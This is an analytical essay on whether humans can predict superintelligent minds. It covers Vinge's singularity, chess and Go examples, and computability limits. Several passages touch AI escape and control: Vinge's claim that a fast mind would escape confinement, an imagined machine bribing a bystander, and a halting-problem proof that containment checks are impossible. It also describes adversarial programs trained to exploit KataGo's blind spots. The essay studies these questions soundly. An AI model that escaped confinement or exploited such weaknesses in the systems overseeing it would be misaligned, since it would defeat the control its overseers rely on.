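# Can we know anything useful about beings smarter than ourselves?

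## What does the helplessness claim say, and what would follow if it were true?

The helplessness claim is that we can know nothing useful about beings smarter than ourselves. Those who hold it usually have in mind a superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. It could be a machine or an improved human brain. Since nobody has met such a mind, the dispute is over what people could know about it in advance, and from what evidence. Science-fiction writers and computer scientists gave the claim its present form, but theologians had long argued over a version of it when they asked whether human beings can judge God's reasons.

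An early statement of the modern version is a rejection letter. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had in mind a sequel to his "Bookworm, Run!" about the first human being with an amplified intellect. When he tried a similar story, the editor John W. Campbell wrote back: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." GreaterWrong's wiki page *Vinge law* reproduces the passage in which Vinge recalled the letter. He concluded from it that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or senile.

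Campbell was talking about fiction, and there he had a point. A novelist has to put the character's reasoning on the page, which is impossible if the novelist cannot do the reasoning. On the same page, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, lists some ways authors can cheat a little, such as planting the solution in an earlier chapter or giving the hero only puzzles that he can solve. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can do in seconds what took the author months. Such tricks make a character look fast, but they are of limited help in giving him thoughts that the author could never have had.

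Still, being unable to write a mind from the inside doesn't mean knowing nothing about it. Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction?* (2025), a blog post, calls Campbell's verdict silly, noting that Campbell published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because a rocket isn't smarter than the people who describe it. The post's better example is *An Immense World*, in which the journalist Ed Yong describes how other species perceive their surroundings, even if none of his readers can imagine being a dog. But Yong was describing minds less capable than his own, and the dispute is about whether we can do the same for minds more capable than ours.

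Vinge (1993) applied the editor's verdict to the real world in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a NASA symposium. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point where people must discard their old models. He thought writers of "hard" science fiction had felt it coming first, because their most diligent extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

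Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours running at a higher speed, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that thinks better than ours. He plainly thought that a dog's mind, run very fast for the equivalent of a thousand years, would not produce one human insight. He suspected that a strongly superhuman mind would be as far above us as we are above dogs.

Yet the essay makes many claims about what would follow the singularity. Vinge had little doubt that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would escape confinement. He thought that any rules strict enough to bind a superhuman mind would make it less able than unbound versions, so competition among humans would favour the more dangerous ones. He considered human extinction possible, and perhaps not the most frightening possibility. The claim about escape concerns only weak superhumanity, so he could reason from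 the case of a fast human being. But he also wrote that our best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. That advice would make little sense if all guesses were equally bad.

### Weaker and stronger versions

People use "unknowable" for claims of very different strength. The weakest is that nobody can predict exactly which actions a smarter being will take. The reasoning behind it, which writers on artificial intelligence call Vinge's principle, is that if you could predict exactly what a smarter agent will do in a domain, you would be as capable as it is there. A stronger claim is that a greater mind would be harder to understand than anything people have had to understand before. The helplessness claim, that we can know nothing useful about smarter beings, is much stronger than either.

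One can accept the claims about exact actions and difficulty and still reject helplessness. A task can be harder than anything before it without being impossible. For example, most students find quantum mechanics harder than anything they studied before, but many still pass the exam.

We also need to define "useful", and the physicist Michael Nielsen offered a workable standard in a 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas. He counted a future as predictable, to some degree, when we have grounds for giving its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability that he would. By this standard the helplessness claim is extreme. It implies that no evidence we could get should change our probabilities on any question about a greater mind that is relevant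 to our decisions, so one justified change on one such question would refute it.

It also matters what the knowledge is about. Suppose a householder calls a locksmith to a jammed door. She does not know his methods, such as which tool he will use or how he will use it. But she can predict the outcome, which is that the door will very probably be open within the hour. She also knows at least one of his goals, which is to collect his fee, and at least one constraint on him, which is that he cannot be at another customer's door across town at the same time. She can know all of this without knowing his methods. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were in a similar position. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that they could not foresee its moves but did know the criterion by which it chose them.

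A defender of the helplessness claim can reply that the householder has dealt with tradesmen before, and that Deep Blue's programmers wrote the criterion themselves. We might have neither advantage with a superintelligence.

### The symposium of 1998

Vinge had to say which version he meant when the economist Robin Hanson organised a written symposium on his essay. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people and 13 sent comments. Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list. This group challenged the word "unknowable", whereas in Vinge's experience earlier critics had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human mind.

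The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated unpredictability from two ideas that people had conflated with it, the arrival of superintelligence and a sudden acceleration of progress. He called unpredictability a very strong claim. It means that no one can learn beforehand what the world will be like after the singularity, which goes further than admitting that we don't know now. Bostrom himself expected a superintelligence to start a sphere of colonies spreading through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and he expected competing agents to behave in part as economic rationality would suggest. A reader may well doubt the prediction about colonies, but doing so means weighing Bostrom's reasons for it, and if the helplessness claim were true, there could be no such reasons.

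Anders Sandberg, another contributor, had complained that when someone announces that we cannot predict anything after the singularity, inquiry stops, much as it does when a believer answers that an event was the will of God. Hanson repeated the complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers who scolded other people for trying to make predictions. When a correspondent later reported that most of his friends had given up predicting even their own lives a year or two ahead, Sandberg (2000), in *Re: Incomplete Singularity*, replied that they were giving up their own rationality.

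Vinge reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He called this mild version "still very credible". He admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, who held that a mind capable of abstract thought could understand a greater one at least in general terms. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong version, though he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years.

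Vinge had found superhumans easier to imagine by supposing that the self-aware part of such a being might be no deeper than a human mind, and would sit on top of an enormous amount of unconscious processing. We would then be dealing with something like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He also reconsidered his earlier conjecture that, after the singularity, any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He conceded that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that no being could attain. So Vinge was already debating outcomes and constraints with his critics, and changing his mind when their reasons were better.

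He did not rebuke his admirers. He said only that he liked to speculate about superhumans despite his intuition, and that if the change came slowly, it would be a matter of life and death for people to do so. Here he concedes a lot, because speculation can save lives only if some of it is better than the rest and people have some way to tell which.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, declared himself mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to how soon the change would come and how fast it would go. Nine days later, in a post included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that big changes will come when we get superhumans. The summary was unkind but had some truth in it. Hardly anyone would dispute the weak version of the claim, that a greater mind would be less understandable than past advances,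 but hardly anything follows from it, and it gives nobody a reason to stop asking questions. The strong version, that such a mind would be literally unknowable, would give such a reason, but Vinge had supported it with an intuition and some analogies. In a later post on the same list, he offered another analogy, putting the coming change on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human being. Hal Finney had already argued there that even insects get some things right about people.

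### Would ignorance leave anything to steer?

Bostrom also argued that anyone who believed the strong claim would lose all reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good result because, if the claim were true, nobody could foresee what present actions would lead to after it. We have a reason to build the being one way rather than another only if we expect that way to give better results, and someone who knows nothing useful about the being cannot expect that.

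This seems right, but it does not show that the claim is false. A defender can accept the conclusion and say that steering is pointless. To refute him, Bostrom would need to add the premise that we do have reason to steer. Any evidence for that premise would be evidence about which actions lead to which outcomes, and the defender denies that anyone has such evidence. But the argument does rule out holding the claim while trying to steer.

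That is a difficulty for Vinge's position in 1993. In the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asks whether events can "be guided so that we may survive". In the body, he compares humanity to someone who starts an avalanche. We are free to set the initial conditions, although it may not be clear what the right nudge is. He can hold this view and still think the problem very difficult, but he cannot also think that we know nothing useful, because then he could not recommend looking for the right nudge.

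We could still choose not to make the being. Someone who knows nothing about what a greater mind would do still knows a fair amount about a world without one, and she may prefer that to an unknown outcome. But the unknown outcome might be wonderful, so she needs a rule for choosing under ignorance. A natural rule is to keep options open, which favors waiting, because people can build the being later but may not be able to undo it once they have.

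But the fear that we couldn't undo it already assumes something about greater minds, that they would be hard to switch off. The mere possibility of an irreversible disaster isn't enough reason to wait, because waiting might also lose us some benefit for good. To prefer waiting on this ground, one has to think the disaster likelier or worse than the lost benefit, and a strict believer in helplessness has no view on that. She can still refuse to build the being without making a forecast, for example because she dislikes the unknown or thinks nobody has the right to impose such a gamble on other people. So Bostrom's argument leaves some room to choose whether to build the being, even where it leaves none to choose how.

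Vinge thought this option was unavailable anyway. He argued in 1993 that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of each advance in automation were so compelling that anyone who forbade it would only ensure that someone else got it first. This is a claim about human rivalry, which historians and political scientists can test against evidence such as the record of arms control. The idea that greater minds are unknowable does not support it.

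### Why ignorance is not reassurance

In the March 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, the economist Tyler Cowen used our ignorance of the future to argue for going ahead with AI. Unlike Vinge, he started from the history of technology, arguing that nobody had any real idea at the outset what changes the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. If this is a reason for agnosticism, it applies to machines whether or not they are smarter than we are. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction by AI. His warning about bias also deserves some weight. He argued that destruction is easier to describe than the ways in which a society holds together, so people who argue for long about an open future tend to argue themselves into pessimism.

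Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, charitably read Cowen as asking for appropriate humility in predictions about a period of transformation. But humility alone does not lead to his conclusion that "we should take the plunge". Cowen foresaw the objection that nobody would board a plane while radically uncertain whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway. His argument depends mostly on that premise, which is a forecast. His opinion, near the top of the post, that the good from the new technology will considerably outweigh the bad is also a forecast.

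Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to go from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to "it'll be fine". Alexander gave the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth. Hardly anything could be more uncertain, and nobody would find that comforting. Alexander was a little unfair to Cowen, who had not promised that all would be well and who supported work on making AI safe. He answered the claim that stasis is over only with a joke, that American society excels at strangling innovation.

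Alexander considered whether base rates could repair the inference, but the answer depends on which cases one counts. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has killed off humanity, but a more intelligent species has succeeded an ancestor of ours a dozen or so times, and by Alexander's reckoning it wiped out its predecessor every time. Specialists in human evolution might object to that count, but a person who really knows nothing about the case still has no way to choose between the two lists. Treating an unproven danger as no danger does not help either. Alexander recalled doctors doing this in the first weeks of the coronavirus, before any study had looked at whether it spread between people.

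The remaining option is to count possible outcomes. If the starship's visit could end in a hundred ways and only one of them is our death, the chance of death seems to be 1 per cent, and anyone who thinks of another hundred harmless endings can halve it. Alexander rightly refused to reason like this, since the endings on the list may not be equally specific or equally likely. But his closing rule, that you should give a statement a probability of 50 per cent if you are totally uncertain about it, has the same defect.

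Suppose we know nothing about what a superintelligence would do, so we give every possible ending equal odds. The chance that humanity survives then depends on how we list the endings. If we list only survival and destruction, the chance is 1/2. If we split survival according to whether the being helps us or ignores us, there are three endings and the chance rises to 2/3, although we have learned nothing. If we also split destruction into accidental and deliberate, there are four endings and the chance returns to 1/2.

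The 50 per cent rule also fails when applied to one statement at a time. "It will help us", "it will ignore us" and "it will destroy us" would each get 1/2, for a total of 3/2, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive alternatives cannot add up to more than 1. Alexander could make the more defensible claim that anyone who departs from 50 per cent needs a reason, but anyone who stays there needs one too. He presented his own figure for human extinction through AI, 33 per cent, as the result of long thought, so he did not think himself totally ignorant.

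The missing number matters because the decision turns on it. Let G be what we gain by making the being if things go well, L what we lose if they go badly, both measured against not making it, and p the probability that they go well. In terms of expected value, making it is the better choice only if

p × G > (1 − p) × L, that is, if p > L / (G + L).

p has to exceed 1/2 if the loss would equal the gain, and 9/10 if the loss would be nine times the gain. Someone who knows nothing useful about the being cannot tell whether p is high enough, and can hardly estimate G or L either. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk* suggested that radical uncertainty about safety should make the optimists more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic. It should certainly make both less confident, but they would need evidence to work out where their views should converge.

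Other writers have tried to argue from the same ignorance that we should act urgently. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* holds that unpredictability is consistent with urgency, and gives the example of a terrorist's nuclear bomb triggered by random radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will explode, but everyone nearby should hurry because they know what a nuclear bomb does. If the bomb were replaced by a sealed box about which nobody knew anything, it would no longer be obvious that they should hurry.

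## If the moves cannot be predicted, can the result be?

The best-supported part of the helplessness claim is Vinge's principle, that nobody can predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Since you don't play that well, you can't predict its moves.

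Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, added that exact prediction would take more than equal skill, because you would also have to foresee your opponent's errors, which is a problem of psychology rather than chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to predictors who work without a machine. A commenter there objected that a person could carry out Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. That is true in theory, but the game would be over long before the person had finished the first move, and the principle is about what people can foresee in time to use it.

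The argument rules out knowing every move, but we could still know something about the moves or how the game will end. Yudkowsky was, by his own account, a very weak player who played perhaps two games a year, yet he could predict that Kasparov would win and would not allow checkmate on the next move if he could avoid it. He could also predict that Kasparov was more likely to open by advancing his king's pawn two squares than his king's knight's pawn. The prediction that Kasparov would not leave his queen where Yudkowsky could take it was less reliable, because there might be a reason for the sacrifice that Yudkowsky had missed.

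### Forty moves and one result

Predicting every move of a game can be far harder than predicting its result. Suppose you have a 0.4 probability of guessing each of Deep Blue's moves correctly, and the guesses are independent. Your chance of guessing forty moves in a row is 0.4^40, or about 1 in 10^16. Even if you guessed each move with probability 0.9, you would get all forty only about 1.5 per cent of the time.

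For results, chess players have the Elo formula, which turns the gap between two players' ratings into the score that the weaker one should expect per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

If two players have equal ratings, each has an expected score of 0.5. At a gap of 400 points the weaker player's expected score is about 0.09, and at 800 points it is about 0.01. So as the stronger player improves, the weaker one usually gets worse at predicting the moves but better at predicting the result. Writers on artificial intelligence call this combination Vingean uncertainty.

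Ratings summarise the results of earlier games, so the formula predicts from players' records, without any insight into how strong players think. A householder trusts a locksmith with good references in much the same way.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what a weak chess player can mean by calling Kasparov better than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". The weak player can only guess that each man will make the best move he himself can see, so in any given position his guess is the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better is a belief about the final position, with more probability on wins for Kasparov and less on draws and losses. This prediction is vague because a huge number of positions count as wins, but many other positions could still prove him wrong.

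Yudkowsky gives the example of riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at each crossing, but he can predict that they will arrive. He would predict the same if the friend lived elsewhere and took a different route. To make this prediction, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the city.

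Some readers found this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One pointed out that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom of the machine, by a path that is very hard to calculate, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. Another replied that someone who knew the odds of a bounce to the left or right at every bumper could work out that the ball would reach the bottom, but that knowing the odds on each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict that he will win unless one also knows that he is trying to.

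A third reader compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He saw no mystery in this, because the thermostat switches the heating on and off as needed to reach that temperature. This seems right, and it helps the case against helplessness, because it means we can predict the result without special insight into great minds. It also suggests that the prediction can fail when the goal is out of reach, as when a thermostat is set to 20°C in a room with the windows open in a hard frost.

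### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment on Arbital answers the objection that results are easier to predict than moves only because they are vaguer. On this view, predicting a result is like predicting that it will rain in April without naming the days, which is easy but uninteresting. In the thought experiment, you write down a probability for every move Deep Blue might make on each turn of a game. An imaginary player called RandomBlue then picks its move at random using your probabilities, so if you gave a knight move 30 per cent, RandomBlue plays it 30 per cent of the time.

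In every position, you have the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue has no chess knowledge beyond your own, and it plays worse than you because you would always choose the best move you saw, while RandomBlue chooses it only some of the time. The results are equally vague in both cases, so vagueness can't explain why you make opposite predictions.

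A simplified game shows where the difference comes from. Suppose it has ten critical positions, each with five plausible moves, only one of which doesn't lose. You can't tell which one, so you give each move a probability of 1/5, whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing. But you believe that Deep Blue will find the saving move every time, whichever it is. RandomBlue will find it one time in five, so its chance of surviving all ten positions is (1/5)^10, or about 1 in 10 million.

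You can be in this state only because your computing power is limited. Someone with unlimited computing power would work out which of the five moves saved the game. If she was also sure that Deep Blue would find it, she would give that move a probability of 1, and RandomBlue, drawing from her list, would play it too.

The same holds for whole games. The probability of a game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it. If we added up these products for every possible game that Deep Blue wins, we would get the same total for RandomBlue. Nobody can do this sum, because 20 choices on each of 40 turns give 20^40, or about 10^52, sequences of Deep Blue's moves alone. So our belief about the result has to come from somewhere else, such as Deep Blue's record or its programmers' knowledge of how it chooses moves.

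Being well calibrated about the moves would not help. A person is well calibrated if things he gives a 10 per cent probability happen about 10 per cent of the time. In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky noted that someone who knows only the rules of chess can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of 37 legal moves a probability of 1/37.

### What does a surprising move show?

The belief that Deep Blue will find the saving move, whichever it is, is an example of a more general idea, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls efficiency. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you, within some domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much of what it wants as the best strategy you can think of. It is epistemically efficient relative to you if you can't predict in which direction its estimates will be wrong.

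An efficient agent can still make mistakes. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star. But if you had a good reason to expect its estimate to be 10 per cent too high, it could use the same reason to correct the estimate.

The nearest familiar case is the price of widely traded shares. Prices are often wrong, sometimes badly, but there is good reason to disbelieve anyone who claims to reliably predict 10 per cent changes in the shares of big American companies a month ahead. Other traders could use the same reasoning, and their trades would already have moved the price. The analogy covers only estimates, because a stock market doesn't choose between plans. As Arbital remarks, nobody has found a way to make one design a nuclear plant. Companies do choose between plans, but they are not efficient. A company's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive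 whom investors had considered a mistake for years.

If a chess program is efficient relative to you and makes a move you thought was bad, you should conclude that the move is better than you thought, or that the one you expected was worse. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you should conclude that it has blundered. So you can't judge a player's strength from a surprising move alone. One reader of Yudkowsky's post observed that a player who moves entirely at random also surprises you often, and that each surprise makes you surer of winning. Surprise tends to strengthen whatever you already believed about your opponent, which is dangerous if you were wrong.

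Predicting the result without predicting the moves worked well for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In 2016 it played five games against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. DeepMind put the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game at 1 in 10,000, according to its own account, reproduced on the website History of Information. AlphaGo won that game and the match. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but that the move changed his mind and AlphaGo was surely creative.

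The program's design also gave a reason to take the move seriously. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, points out that AlphaGo's search could select a move so unlikely for a human only if the program assigned it a very high value. RandomBlue, by contrast, would play such a move by chance once in 10,000 times.

Lee played a surprising move of his own in the fourth game, his 78th, which DeepMind gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It too was a strong move and led to his only win, but he lost the match. Both moves are famous partly because they worked, and nobody keeps a comparable list of surprising moves that led to losses.

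Kasparov seems to have made the same inference in 1997, with much worse results. In an account broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2014), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, said the computer was clearly losing near the end of the first game. It was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second it switched to a completely different one. Its designers later attributed the move to a bug. Kasparov won the game, but according to Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, the author Nate Silver has argued that Kasparov took the odd move for a sign of superior intelligence, and that it badly shook his confidence. Deep Blue won two of the remaining five games and drew the other three.

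Boyd concedes that nobody will ever fully understand how the move affected Kasparov, so we can't say that the bug decided the match. The inference was still poor, because Deep Blue was not efficient relative to Kasparov, who had just outplayed it, and a brilliant move could achieve hardly anything in a lost position.

Suppose a program plays a strange-looking move out of insight once in 50 moves and because of a fault once in 1,000. A strange move is then twenty times more likely to come from insight than from a fault. But if the position is already lost and insight produces only one strange move in 5,000, a fault is five times more likely than insight. The more likely explanation for a strange move therefore depends on the position, even when the program's strength stays the same. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that analysts who later studied Deep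 Blue's logs found several big mistakes in them.

### Superhuman players that lose to amateurs' methods

A fault that appears once in a match hardly affects the prediction that the stronger player will win, but one that an opponent can exploit repeatedly makes that prediction much less reliable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo by playing games against it. This took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

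The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting far stronger than the best human players. It won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. It was otherwise a poor player that human amateurs could beat. For most of a typical game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional given that advantage would practically never lose to anyone.

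The adversary lost to amateurs but beat KataGo, a program that beats professionals, nearly every time. The Elo formula cannot account for this because it gives each player a single number, so anyone who loses to amateurs should have almost no chance against a program that beats professionals.

Longer search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo took 10 million search steps per move. That much search takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

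KataGo's developer then began to start a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The later networks resisted the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and won 47 per cent of their games against one of them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on newer versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, attacker and defender took turns to improve over nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the older design was to blame. New attackers beat all three:

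| Defence | Attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences partly worked. The program produced by the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had already met. A newly trained attacker beat it 81 per cent of the time when the program took 512 search steps per move, but only 4 per cent of the time when it took 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. But they also found attackers that won with rings of a slightly different shape, which a human player would have handled as easily as the old ones.

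The prediction "it will win" therefore needs a qualification about the opponent. KataGo's record against people who were trying to play good Go was poor evidence of how it would do against an opponent looking only for its blind spots. This may apply less to a superintelligence. The attackers practised on a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats, while a superintelligence might learn from its own, or not let anyone have a copy.

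Still, amateurs now know something very useful about players far stronger than themselves, so these results don't support a belief in helplessness. Once an expert has got KataGo to close the ring, they can predict the end of the game better than KataGo can.

### Outside the game

One fair objection is that the world, unlike chess or Go, has no fixed rules or stated goal. The lack of fixed rules matters less than one might expect, since passengers still reach the airport even though a city is much less orderly than a chessboard. More freedom can even make the result easier to predict, because it gives the agent more ways to reach its goal. A driver who finds a road closed can usually take another, whereas a chess player who has lost his queen may have no way left to win.

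More freedom does make the means harder to foresee. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent uncontainable when we can't take in all its possible strategies. In the strong form, the agent knows facts we don't and uses them in ways we couldn't recognise beforehand as successful. Somebody from the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces. If you showed him a sketch of an air conditioner, he wouldn't see why it should work, because he wouldn't know the physics.

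He could still predict the result. If the people with the sketch had cooled several other houses, he would have good reason to expect his own to be cool by evening, and he could check by walking in. He could not foresee the side effects, for instance that some of the gases used as coolants would damage the ozone layer, which he had never heard of. If you know only that an agent will get what it wants, you can't predict the effects it doesn't care about. This is a serious limit, since those effects may matter more to us than whether the agent succeeds. The passenger in the car worries less about side effects because he knows a lot about what else his friend wants, including not to run anyone over.

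It can also be hard to tell where a domain ends. At noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw with a person who knows the basic strategy, one of many limits that no amount of intelligence removes. Arbital adds that the machine might turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player in the face. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that predicting a draw depends on an assumption about where the machine can act.

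So the inference from skill to result holds only under certain conditions:

1. You know at least roughly what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. You have evidence that it is good at achieving such things, in circumstances and against opponents like the present ones.
3. The goal is attainable with the means that the agent has. Kasparov could not win with a bare king.
4. Neither luck nor a rival of similar strength has much influence on the result. The best poker player in the world loses plenty of single hands.
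5. You predict only what the agent is aiming at, and leave open how it will get there and what else will happen.

Great ability is part of the definition of a superintelligence, so any superintelligence would seem to meet the second condition. But someone would still have to establish that a particular being was a superintelligence, without a long record to go by. Even a long record might not be enough, since KataGo's looked excellent until researchers trained a program to beat it.

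The first condition is harder to meet. The passenger knew where his friend was heading because the friend had offered to drive him to the airport. Learning the goals of a greater mind is a separate problem, and a mistake about them gets worse as the agent gets better. If the friend is really driving to the harbour, the passenger is wrong to expect the airport, and the better the friend drives, the more likely they are to reach the harbour.

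## Do theorems about computation prove that greater minds are unpredictable?

Some well-known theorems limit what anyone can predict about a program, and a defender of the helplessness claim might cite them as more general evidence than examples like chess games and trips to the airport. To support the claim, the theorems would have to apply to greater minds in particular, and to rule out useful knowledge as well as perfect knowledge.

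### Predicting every sequence

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked how complicated a program must be to predict well. Each predictor is a program that reads the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns to predict a sequence if, from some point on, it never guesses wrong. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

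He measured the complexity of a sequence, written K, by the length of the shortest program that generates it. An endless row of 0s has a very low complexity. A sequence that begins with the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one, because the program has to contain the results. The complexity of a predictor is likewise the length of the shortest program that does the same job. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, then

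K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on n. So a predictor of all such sequences must itself be about as complex as the most complex of them.

The proof constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. You run the predictor, write down the opposite of its guess, and repeat. Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and after that always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence is then 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A program can generate this sequence using only the predictor p and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the complexity of the sequence is at most K(p) + c. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, because p cannot learn it. Therefore K(p) + c > n.

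This resembles a mathematical version of Vinge's principle, with "complex" in place of "smart", but complexity is different from intelligence. A short program could play perfect chess, given enough time, by searching every line of play to the end, while a long list of coin tosses is complex but has no intelligence.

The theorem also applies only to predictors that must be able to predict every sequence up to some complexity. A predictor of one kind of sequence can be far simpler than the sequences it predicts. Legg gives the example of a long random string followed by 0s forever. The sequence can be as complex as you like, but a program that always predicts 0 will be right about every term after the random string.

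Another of Legg's results further weakens the theorem as evidence that we can't predict greater minds. He showed that one short program can learn to predict every sequence that a machine can generate reasonably fast. Here, "reasonably fast" means that the machine produces the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. A machine that acts at a steady pace easily meets this condition. So if we treat a superintelligence's behaviour as such a sequence, ignoring what it learns from the world along the way, a program that predicts it need not be complex.

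This short program is useless in practice. After reading n digits, it runs every program up to n digits long for 2^(n+1) steps each. When n is only 100, that is about 2^202, or 6 × 10^60, steps. The obstacle is a lack of computing time, as it was with Deep Blue.

The contrary sequence does suggest how a greater mind could defeat our forecasts, by working them out and doing the opposite. Stating our forecasts as probabilities would not help, since Legg showed that a sequence can always take the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. But this depends more on access to the forecast than on intelligence, since even a child who hears that she is about to say yes can say no. It can also conflict with the mind's own goals. A chess program that always played the move you least expected would lose most of its games, so a superintelligence could behave like this without harming its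 goals only when it hardly cared which option it took.

Legg's last theorem is that, above some value of n, no consistent formal system can prove that any particular program learns to predict every sequence of complexity up to n. If there were such a proof, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one, and then output the predictor. Apart from some fixed instructions, the search program would need only the number n, which takes ten binary digits to write when n is 1,000. Yet the predictor would have a complexity of about n or more, which is a contradiction because its complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

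Legg estimated that the limit is on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system. He concluded that the development of very general prediction programs must at some point become mainly experimental. But experiments also give us knowledge. People learned how strong chess programs were from their results, without any proof.

### Checking every program

The best-known limit on prediction is the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument resembles Legg's contrary sequence. If you had such a procedure, you could write a program that applied it to the program's own text and then did the opposite. The program would run for ever if the answer was that it stops, and stop if the answer was that it runs for ever, so either answer would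 be wrong.

Henry Rice extended the result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applied these results to dangerous machines. Suppose a procedure called Harm could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program that first runs T on I, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T stops, so Harm could be used to tell whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so Harm cannot exist.

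The reduction is correct, but T does not have to be intelligent for the new program to be very hard to predict. T could be a few lines of code that test the even numbers above 2 in turn and stop at the first that is not the sum of two primes. To say whether the new program was harmful, you would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to do for centuries.

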